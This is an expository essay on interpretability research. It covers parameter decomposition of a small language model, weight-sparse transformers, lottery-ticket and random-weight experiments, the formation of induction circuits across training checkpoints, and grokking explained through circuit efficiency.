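Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into pieces, ideally with one operation in each, whereas circuit searches look for a subset of the existing heads, neurons and connections that can do a task. Parameter decomposition recovers the expected pieces in several toy networks. In a small language model, it found about 10,000 pieces in use, with about 205 active on each token. The total comes close to a count of the transformations in the model's weights, but it depends on what the method treats as a piece and leaves out any transformation that ordinary text never uses.

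### Why activations can't give a count

Activations are the results of a computation on particular inputs, so counting their features is different from counting the operations in the weights. Suppose a network stores five features in two dimensions and then passes them through a layer that copies its input unchanged. The activations on both sides contain five features, but the layer's weights perform only one operation. A transcoder could describe this layer with five features, or with fifty if each covered a narrower range of inputs, and nothing in the layer would make either number correct. Activations also don't show operations that the chosen inputs did not trigger.

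Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore proposed decomposing the weights. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and look for pieces $P_1,\dots,P_C$ of the same length that meet three requirements. The pieces must add up to $\theta$. The network should need only a few of them to produce its output on any given input. Each piece should also be simple, which means that it involves few layers and consists of matrices of low rank. (A matrix of rank one reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output.)

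Each requirement rules out a useless way to split the network. If pieces didn't have to be simple, the whole network could count as one piece. Treating every weight as its own piece would make the pieces very simple, but the network would need nearly all of them for every input. Without the first requirement, the pieces could produce the right outputs by a method unrelated to the one the network uses.

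### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

The method that Braun and colleagues designed trains the pieces by gradient descent. For each input $x$, it runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output. It then adds up the $k$ pieces with the largest contributions to get a new set of weights, $\kappa(x)$, and runs the network again with those alone. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

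$$\mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta,\sum_c P_c\Big),\qquad D\big(f_\theta(x),f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big),\qquad \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }k}\ \sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p.$$

The first measures how far the pieces are from adding up to the original weights, and the second measures how much the two outputs differ. In the third, the $\lambda$s are the singular values of each active piece's matrices. With $p$ below 1, this penalty pushes many singular values to zero, which lowers the matrices' rank.

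The first test used a toy network from Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two dimensions. Each column of its weight matrix matters only when the corresponding feature is present, so the correct decomposition has five pieces, one per column. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition can't find all five, because they return at most two pieces for a matrix of rank two. Braun and colleagues found pieces whose average cosine similarity with the corresponding columns was 0.998, but they were about 11% too short, probably because the simplicity penalty also shrinks the pieces.

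The method does not scale well. Each piece is as large as the whole network, so 10,000 pieces of a network with 28 million weights would require storing 280 billion numbers. The experimenter also has to guess $k$, the number of active pieces, in advance.

### Removing pieces by random amounts

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each matrix into pieces of rank one:

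$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

A rank-one piece of a 768 by 768 matrix can be described with 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. The matrix can be split into more pieces than it has dimensions, which allows for computation in superposition.

Small trained networks predict the importance $g_c(x)$ of each piece for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

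$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between absent and complete. Training rewards matching the original output with these random strengths and penalises high importance values, so a piece should get a high value only if the network needs it.

Partial removal exposes pieces whose effects cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would miss them. But if their random strengths are 0.9 and 0.2, the logit changes by 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, and the method has to rate at least one of the pieces as important.

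Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the five columns with lengths within 1% of the correct values. When they added a copying layer to the network, as in the example above, the method found five pieces for the features and two that together made up the copying layer's two-dimensional identity matrix. The earlier method failed on this network.

Another test used the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs that Bhagat and colleagues later criticised. Both methods split its input matrix into 100 pieces, one per input. For the output matrix, the earlier method found 100 pieces, while the newer one found 50 that always switched on together, in effect a single operation. Bushnaq and colleagues blame a poor choice of $k$ for the earlier result. But when they set the penalty on importance too high, their method also split the output matrix into roughly 100 pieces, so the count depends on a penalty that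 researchers have to choose.

This network is also a weak test because the critique by Bhagat and colleagues makes the correct way to split it uncertain. The 100 input pieces match how the neurons are connected to the inputs, but that doesn't show that the network computes 100 separate functions.

### A decomposed language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version of the method to a whole language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They used random strengths and also had a second optimiser choose the strengths that would do the most damage.

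They use an extreme example to show why the tests must be strict. Someone could invent a separate piece for each training input that gives the right output on its own, then add one last piece so that they all sum to the original weights. Each input would need only one piece, but the pieces would amount to a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. Requiring the pieces to work with any combination of the unneeded ones present rules this out, because the invented pieces would interfere with one another.

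The method started with 38,912 rank-one pieces for the model's 24 weight matrices. By the end of training, 9,972 were in use, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero on each token. Those 205 pieces contain 1% to 3% as many numbers as the matrices. For each set of pieces tested, the table shows how well the model predicts text and how much of its original training it had needed to reach the same loss.

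| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces in full, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 pieces therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour but lose most of what it learned late in training. The supposedly unimportant pieces must collectively contribute something, since keeping them at random strengths works better than removing them.

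Some combinations of these pieces also severely damage the model's predictions. The KL divergence from the original predictions (zero if the predictions are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst strengths and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that no method should have to pass this test perfectly, though they don't know how much robustness is enough. If many inactive circuits each add a little interference, an optimiser can keep the ones that push the output in one direction and remove the rest.

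When the number of available pieces was varied from half to four times the original, the method always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, which is the best evidence that the count reflects something in the model. (These figures are below 9,972 because they include only pieces active at least once per million tokens.) In transcoders trained on the same model, by contrast, the number of features in use rose roughly in proportion to the dictionary size. In one comparison, 57% of a small transcoder's features had more than one close match in a larger one, versus 2.7% for weight pieces.

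The pieces themselves vary more between runs than their number does. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the average cosine between a piece and its closest match was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. This measure is strict because a piece must match in both the direction it reads and the direction it writes, but even separately, those directions reached only about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

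The pieces also show why counting attention heads is a poor way to count mechanisms. In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that showed it, so counting previous-token heads would give several mechanisms where the weights seem to have one.

### Six pieces or 150

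Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for circuits made of these pieces. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her" when everything else is removed, and found six. Four carry information about the princess's gender to the position of "lost", and the other two detect the verb and promote a pronoun.

This six-piece circuit is easy to understand, and it gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. But when an optimiser was allowed to put back parts of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The circuit is enough to promote "her" but not to hold back the parts of the model that favour other words. A search using random partial removal found a 14-piece circuit, which failed the same test.

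Searching with the worst strengths gave a circuit of 150 pieces, which kept a probability of 0.443. The same search for "The prince lost his crown" returned 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear in the princess circuit at the same positions. The shared pieces include some that detect the verb, but not those that carry the femaleness of "princess".

The number 150 may be too high, because an optimiser that works on a single prompt can exploit interference that is harmless elsewhere. When the researchers evaluated the full decomposition, they prevented this by making the optimiser use the same strengths for many texts at once. Even so, the gap between six and 150 shows how much the size of a circuit can depend on the kind of ablation.

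### Training with most weights at zero

A different approach is to train a network whose mechanisms are separate from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training progressed. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

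Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they trained a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the error low, and they replaced each removed node's activation with its average. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. The remaining nodes form the task's circuit. At the same level of error, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

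One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, so the model outputs a matching mark. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections in total, most of which play no part in this task.

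A second circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another, using an attention head that averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the model should close long nested lists incorrectly. The full sparse model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

With the total number of parameters fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but raised the model's prediction loss. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and GPT-2 small has 85 million in its layers. They also think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best language models, because training them is so inefficient.

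### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

A 2026 replication on models trained on simple stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the circuits can misrepresent the model. It replaced removed nodes with zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages did.

In one test, the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, an arbitrary rule that the model is unlikely to have learned. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". The search can therefore assemble a behaviour that the full model doesn't have, which illustrates the mask-search objection.

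Other circuits performed a real task in the wrong way. In sentences with two people, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

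These results are evidence against the pruning method, but not necessarily against sparse training. The proposed remedy for parts that cancel each other out is to remove nodes partially, by random or worst-case amounts. The princess example suggests that random amounts may not be enough. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with stricter pruning. The bracket circuit has better support than most, because the prediction based on it held in the full model.

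### What the number of pieces means

The number of operations could be higher or lower than the roughly 10,000 pieces. Each piece belongs to a single matrix, so one operation can need several pieces, such as the four that represent "princess" as female. One piece can also contain several operations. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that in Gibson's hand-designed network, 64 small circuits could merge into eight rank-one pieces without raising the importance penalty. They added a penalty on frequently used pieces to discourage this, but one of the princess pieces still responds to scientific text as well as to women's names.

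The count also covers only operations the model needs on the training text, because the method separates pieces by when the model needs them. Any operations it never needs there would be mixed together in the leftover weights, so the count can't test the selection account's prediction of idle transformations. The 205 active pieces per token do fit the weaker idea that a trained model uses a small part of its stored operations at a time, although the method's penalties favour that result.

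Counting the mechanisms in weight-sparse models can't provide the missing count for ordinary networks, because forcing most weights to zero changes what a network learns. Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models to imitate the layers of an existing dense model, using learned maps to convert between the two models' activations, but their results are preliminary.

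## Whether training finds circuits or builds them

Gradient descent probably builds most of a transformer's circuits, starting from faint traces of them in the random initial weights. Untrained networks contain a surprising amount of usable structure. But the experiments that use it rely on another optimisation to choose which weights to keep or how to encode the input, and that optimisation supplies much of the solution.

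### The selection argument

The argument that training selects existing circuits starts from the number of subnetworks. A network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ of them, one for each way of keeping some weights and removing the rest. With so many, some should approximate useful functions by chance, even before training. Gradient descent would then only have to strengthen those and weaken the others.

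Several versions of this idea share the name "lottery ticket". Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large random network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone for no more steps than the full network. The strong form, as stated in *Slot Machines* (2021), holds that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that, without any training of its weights, performs as well as a conventionally trained network with the same number of parameters. A looser claim is that training a full network amounts to searching an ensemble of candidate circuits in parallel.

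Only the looser claim is about ordinary training, and it has the least evidence. Frankle and Carbin suggested a version of it, in which gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights, but they labelled it an untested conjecture. It could be false even if their main hypothesis is true, because a network may contain a subnetwork that could have learned the task alone, while training the whole network produces something else.

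### Winning tickets still need training

To find a winning ticket, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed its smallest weights and reset the rest to their original random values. They repeated this over several rounds, then trained what was left. In a network of 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network did, and one with 3.6% learned about as fast as the full network.

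Both the pattern of connections and the initial values mattered. When the researchers kept the 21% ticket's connections but drew new random values for them, it took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate.

A winning ticket is therefore only a good starting point for training, far short of a ready-made circuit. In larger networks, the initial weights aren't even a good starting point. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) applied the procedure to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The ticket reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network. The same connections with new random initial values reached 73.4%, almost as high as the ticket.

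"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" traced the tickets' failure to the first part of training. The researchers made two copies of a network with identical initial weights, trained them on the same data in different random orders, and tested networks whose weights were a mixture of the two. In every network except the small digit classifier, the mixtures did no better than guessing. If the researchers trained the network for a while before copying it, the mixtures worked as well as the copies. The training needed before copying was 3% of the total for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and 20% for ResNet-50. Tickets also worked in these networks when the weights that survived pruning were reset to values saved early in training.

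The order of the data could still change the final solution in these larger networks, so their initial weights did not determine it. Tickets for ResNet-20 did work from the initial weights when the learning rate was a tenth of the usual one, probably because smaller steps kept the network closer to where it started. This exception supports the selection account a little, but the full network was about 3 points less accurate at that learning rate.

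These were all image classifiers. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) describes a similar pattern in earlier language research, which found subnetworks that could match the full model early in a transformer's training but not at initialisation.

### Masks on random weights

A mask is a list of which weights to keep. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that some masks make an untrained digit classifier far more accurate than the 10% expected by chance. The first such masks were made by training the network and listing the weights that ended up large, so applying them to the untrained weights added information from training.

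Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched for masks directly. They gave every weight a score, used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent while the weights stayed fixed. In a wide ResNet-50 with random weights, they found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 but matched its accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark.

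Their explanation for why such subnetworks exist is a probability argument. Let $q$ be the tiny chance that a given subnetwork is close enough to a good solution, and $S$ the number of subnetworks. Treating them as independent, the chance that none is close enough is

$$(1-q)^S,$$

which approaches zero as the network gets wider, because $S$ grows so quickly. In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Malach and colleagues proved that pruning a large enough random network can approximate any target network whose weights stay within fixed limits.

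The proofs require many random weights, but those weights need no useful structure. For example, 20 random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, and for almost any target in that range, at least one subset sums to within 0.0001 of it. Choosing that subset specifies the target to about four decimal places, but the same 20 numbers would work equally well for almost any other target. Later proofs use sums like these to build each weight of the target network from spare random weights.

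A mask that keeps half the weights can carry almost one bit of information per weight. For the 85 million parameters in GPT-2 small's layers, that is about 10.6 megabytes, half of what those parameters could store as facts at 2 bits each. A good mask need not use all of this capacity, but because a mask can hold so much information, a successful search over masks is weak evidence that the solution was already in the weights.

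The search also resembles ordinary training closely. Let $Z_u$ be the output of neuron $u$, $I_v$ the input to neuron $v$, $w_{uv}$ the weight between them and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weight, while Ramanujan and colleagues change the score $s_{uv}$:

$$w_{uv}\leftarrow w_{uv}-\alpha\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}Z_u,\qquad s_{uv}\leftarrow s_{uv}-\alpha\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}Z_u\,w_{uv}.$$

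The two updates use the same error signal, so gradient descent also produces the mask. Gradient descent gives too much help here if a fair test must limit how much help a transformation gets.

Even a perfect mask would not show that ordinary training uses the same subnetwork, because the subnetwork works only once the other weights are removed. In the full network, its output is combined with theirs, and gradient descent responds to the combined error. Masks can also misrepresent trained models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which replicated Gao and colleagues' work on sparse models, found circuits that solved a task by attending evenly to the text, although the full model relied on uneven attention.

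A better test would compare the subnetwork that a mask search finds in the initial weights with the one that survives pruning after ordinary training. If the two subnetworks were nearly identical across many networks, that would be strong evidence that training strengthens circuits that already work.

### Training only the embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested untrained transformers without removing any weights. They froze the attention and MLP layers at their random initial values and trained only the embedding, position and unembedding tables. If the model learned a task, the frozen layers could already perform it under some encoding of the inputs and outputs.

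The experiments used two-layer models on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, finding the value that followed a marker earlier in the text, adding ten-digit numbers, and judging whether a string of parentheses balances. The table gives accuracy in percent on new examples.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Same, training only the unembedding | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
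|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Marker lookup | 100 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100 | 27.3 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Parentheses | 100 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100 |

The wide random models solved every task. On marker lookup, which normally requires an induction circuit, one head attended from each value to its marker, and a head in the next layer attended from the final marker to the matching value. The frozen layers already contained both heads' matrices, so training only had to adjust the embeddings so that tokens lay along directions those matrices happened to match up.

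This is the best evidence that training selects circuits already present in an untrained transformer. It fits the theorem by Hänni and colleagues that a wide random layer already contains many simple functions. But training only the unembedding was not enough for the model to learn modular addition. It memorised 48% of the sums in its training set and did no better than chance on new ones.

The embeddings also did part of the computation. For modular addition, they arranged the numbers in circles, as fully trained networks do, which is a large part of the clock algorithm. The two trained tables, each with 199 rows and 1,024 columns, contain about 400,000 parameters, which is plenty for this. In the parentheses task, which has only four tokens, the trained tables contain roughly 70,000 parameters, mostly for positions, while the frozen layers contain about 25 million. The random layers probably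 contributed more to this task than to modular addition. A random head attends fairly evenly, so if the embeddings give opening and closing parentheses opposite values, the head's average shows whether there are equal numbers of each.

At width 16, full training reached 97% on modular addition, while training only the embeddings reached 1.3%. Zhong and Andreas explain the successes of embedding-only training as "subspace selection", in which the trained embeddings steer the activations into a few dimensions where the random layers happen to perform the right computation. This works when the task needs few dimensions compared with the model's width. A wide random layer is more likely to contain a suitable subspace, so narrow models need their layers trained too.

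Frozen random layers did much worse when the task had no rule to learn. On random pairs of numbers, each with a random answer, a fully trained model of width 128 stored 2.88 bits per parameter, while a model of the same width with frozen random layers stored 0.41 bits per trainable parameter. Random transformers trained on simple children's stories produced grammatical text that mostly made no sense, and they had to be much wider than fully trained models to reach the same loss. Selecting among random transformations may therefore work well for small algorithms, but it is a very inefficient way to get a language model.

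### Readable features in random transformers

Random networks can also look interpretable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from text that activated it. A judge then used the description to decide whether the tokens marked in a passage matched the feature's activity.

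In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. These scores were near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The gap between the scores for trained and random weights was wider in small models.

This is probably because a random network still gives the same token a similar vector each time. A sparse autoencoder can find that vector, and the judge can recognise it as a word such as "cat". Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer.

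This result suggests that a high average interpretability score does not prove that a method has found what a model learned. It does not cast doubt on features that researchers have tested by changing them and observing the effect on the output. It also gives little support to the selection account, because the features that looked interpretable in random models mostly recorded which token was present. Measured abstractness increased with depth only in trained models, though the measure is crude because a feature could respond to many unrelated tokens without being abstract.

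### How an induction circuit can form

It seems that gradient descent shouldn't be able to build the induction circuit. Neither of the circuit's two heads contributes to it without the other, so it seems neither could improve first.

A small model shows why this isn't an obstacle. Let $a$ and $b$ measure how well the two heads do their parts, and let the strength of the circuit be their product, with 1 as full strength. If the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, gradient descent changes them at the rates

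$$\frac{da}{dt}=b(1-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a(1-ab).$$

Each head improves in proportion to the other's strength. If both started at exactly zero, neither would improve, but random weights almost never give exactly zero. If both start at 0.001, the circuit starts at a millionth of its full strength. It takes 5.8 units of time to reach 10%, and only 1.8 more to reach 80%. Olsson and colleagues saw this pattern of a long period of apparent inactivity followed by a rapid rise when induction heads formed.

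Real heads may form more easily, because crude versions of both parts already help. A new attention head attends roughly evenly to all earlier tokens, so the residual stream at each position contains a faint mixture of them. In the sequence A B C A B, a later head that looks for positions containing traces of B would attend slightly more to C than to the first A, which raises the probability of C a little. The more the first head concentrates on the immediately preceding token, the more useful the later head becomes. A previous-token head can also develop before any induction head exists, because it helps with other tasks such as recognising common word pairs.

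Multiplication also amplifies early advantages. Suppose two candidate circuits do the same job, with initial strengths of 0.02 and 0.01, and training raises their total to 1. Each circuit's final strength depends on how many equal factors multiply together to produce it.

| Factors in each circuit | Stronger candidate ends at | Weaker candidate ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
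| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With one factor, both candidates gain equally, but with three, the one that started ahead ends up contributing most of the output. An attention head multiplies several matrices together, and a circuit of two heads multiplies more, so training could easily favour whichever heads started closest to a useful function. This is a form of selection, but the winner in the last row began at 2% of full strength, and in an actual network its weights would also have to change direction, which the example leaves out. Selection may explain which heads come to perform a function, but gradient descent still has to build nearly all of the mechanism.

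There is also a purer form of selection, which holds when the weights barely move during training. The network's output is then approximately

$$f(x,\theta_0+\Delta)\approx f(x,\theta_0)+\sum_i \Delta_i\,\frac{\partial f(x,\theta_0)}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

The initial weights fix every derivative, so training only decides how much of each one to add. Some extremely wide networks behave like this. With a standard loss and a steady learning rate, however, such a network's loss falls fastest at the start and ever more slowly after that, so it can't stay flat and then drop. The abrupt formation of induction heads is evidence that transformers don't learn this way. (Training usually begins with a rising learning rate, which could produce some of the delay.)

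### The same algorithm with different heads

Most circuit research examines only the finished model. In a 2023 interview with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan distinguished the algorithms in a final network from the reasons training put them there. A finished model is poor evidence about those reasons because it doesn't show what the circuit looked like earlier in training or which alternatives disappeared.

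Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, provide some of that history. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed four simple tasks through 154 checkpoints of the Pythia models, which trained on 300 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. The name-mover heads for indirect object identification (IOI) appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or as the models learned the task.

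Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn sooner. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the pace of the 160-million-parameter model. If the main obstacle were finding a good subnetwork by luck, larger models should have had a growing advantage, because they contain vastly more subnetworks. This evidence is only suggestive, since the larger Pythia models also trained with lower learning rates, which could hide such an advantage. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the models learned at similar times because they all saw the same data, and so encountered the most common patterns equally often.

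The heads in a circuit could change long after it had formed. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while other heads continued to perform that function. Near the end of training, the main successor head, which predicts the next item in sequences such as days of the week, lost that role as a head six layers deeper took it over. Performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

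Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm had changed too by working out the IOI circuit at the end of training and measuring how much its steps mattered at earlier checkpoints. For each step, they removed the heads responsible and divided the resulting damage by the damage from removing every head that could have contributed. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. None shifted dramatically when heads changed roles. The same steps also mattered in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, although Pythia-160m, unlike the others, did not use duplicate-token heads.

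The test looks for the final algorithm at earlier stages, so it could miss a second method that the model used for a while and then dropped. A ratio of 50% does not rule this out. The study also covers only one model family and tasks that small models can do. Still, the swaps are hard to reconcile with the idea that initial weights permanently determine which heads perform which roles, since head 6 of layer 4 lost its role even though it may have had the best start.

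### What training selects

*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) describes two ways circuits could arise. Training could "prune" unwanted circuits from a large initial stock, or circuits could "precipitate", forming from weights that contained nothing as definite as a circuit. The essay began as an attempt to reconcile circuits with gradient descent by treating them as units of selection, as in Darwinian evolution. CarolusRenniusVitellius now thinks the harder problem is defining those units, because the predictions of a selection account vary greatly with the definition.

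In the Pythia models, whether a unit lasts through training depends on what counts as a unit. Head 6 of layer 4 took on a role and later lost it, but the IOI algorithm persisted from the time it formed until the end of training. The answer differs again for connections, since Chen and colleagues found 20 subgraphs of GPT-2 small that could each do the IOI task and that shared many connections.

At each step, gradient descent computes one number per weight, not a separate score for each candidate subnetwork. A network with $N$ weights therefore gets $N$ adjustments, which change its $2^N$ subnetworks together. An update that helps one candidate can damage another that shares its weights. This limits the claim that training searches an exponentially large ensemble in parallel, because the candidates can't improve or worsen independently.

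CarolusRenniusVitellius starts from the intuition that "circuits live together, die together" and proposes identifying circuits by looking for parts that training selects as a group. In the two-head model of induction, this would put $a$ and $b$ in one circuit, because neither can grow without the other. The method would work less well for the name movers, where one head's decline did not cause the others to decline. Parts that can replace one another may belong to the same algorithm even if they never strengthen and weaken together.

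## How training data decides which solution wins

A network can memorise sums or learn to add, and either method can get every training example right. Which method it ends up with depends on how fast gradient descent learns each one, how much weight each needs and how well each fits the data. In small transformers, researchers can often reverse the outcome by changing the data. Pretrained language models seem more likely to end up with both shortcuts and general procedures, which share parts.

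### Memorising first, generalising later

In 2021, Power and colleagues described grokking, in which a network gets perfect accuracy on its training examples but does badly on new ones, then becomes accurate on the new ones after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two circuits, which it studied in one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible sums. One circuit memorises the training sums and forms quickly. The other computes the answers with trigonometry, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that it is still growing long after training accuracy is perfect.

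The network keeps changing because training minimises a loss, not the number of wrong answers. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, $\theta$ is the list of all weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. Larger logits for the right answers reduce the prediction error but need larger weights, which raise the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm, $\lVert\theta\rVert$. If the general circuit is the more efficient one, gradient descent can lower the loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. The training answers stay right throughout, while the answers to new sums improve.

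How far this exchange goes depends on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. In a simple network with $\kappa$ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^\kappa$. A circuit that contributes a logit of $w$ therefore needs a weight norm of $w^{1/\kappa}P$, where $P$ is the norm it needs for a logit of 1. Suppose $P$ is twice as large for the memorising circuit as for the general one, and their logits, $w_M$ and $w_G$, must add up to a fixed total. With one layer, the penalty is proportional to $w_G^2+4w_M^2$ and is smallest when the general circuit supplies 80% of the total. With two layers, it is proportional to $w_G+4w_M$ and is smallest when the general circuit supplies all of it.

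Varma and colleagues used the same rule in a simulation with two lookup tables in place of the circuits. Grokking appeared when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn than the other. When they made it less efficient, the error on new examples never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, it fell from the start.

### How dataset size tips the balance

A general circuit can handle an additional sum without changing, but a memorising circuit has to store it, so memorising should need larger weights as the dataset grows. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. These networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits as the dataset grew, whereas those that used the general circuit did not.

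The theory also predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method loses it when training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums, then continued training them on only a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the omitted sums dropped sharply to almost zero. Changing the strength of weight decay did not change that size, which is expected if the critical size depends only on the circuits' relative efficiency. This is strong evidence for the theory because the researchers changed the training data only by removing examples.

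Near the critical size, a network might also settle into a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums (12% to 16% of the total), at least six ended at intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%. Such cases are hard to produce because the random initial weights also affect how efficient each circuit is.

More data speeds up grokking as well. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained MLPs on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and fitted the time to generalise as

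$$T\propto H^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64},$$

where $H$ is the network's width, $D$ the amount of data, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the data makes generalisation come about four times sooner, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times sooner. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance. It probably fails near the critical size, since Power and colleagues found that the delay grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks.

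Model size matters mainly because it affects how fast a model memorises. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* used modular division and separately measured how long models took to memorise random answers. Memorising data that would fill a fraction $f$ of a model's capacity took about $12e^{11.1f}$ epochs (passes through the data), which is about 3,100 epochs for half the capacity and 37 for a tenth. Small models generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise everything, because they learned to divide sooner than they could memorise. Larger models memorised first and generalised later, which is known as grokking. The model size at which memorising and learning to divide took equally long roughly predicted the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset.

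### What weight decay leaves unexplained

Grokking can also happen without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues therefore accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has a similar built-in bias toward efficient circuits.

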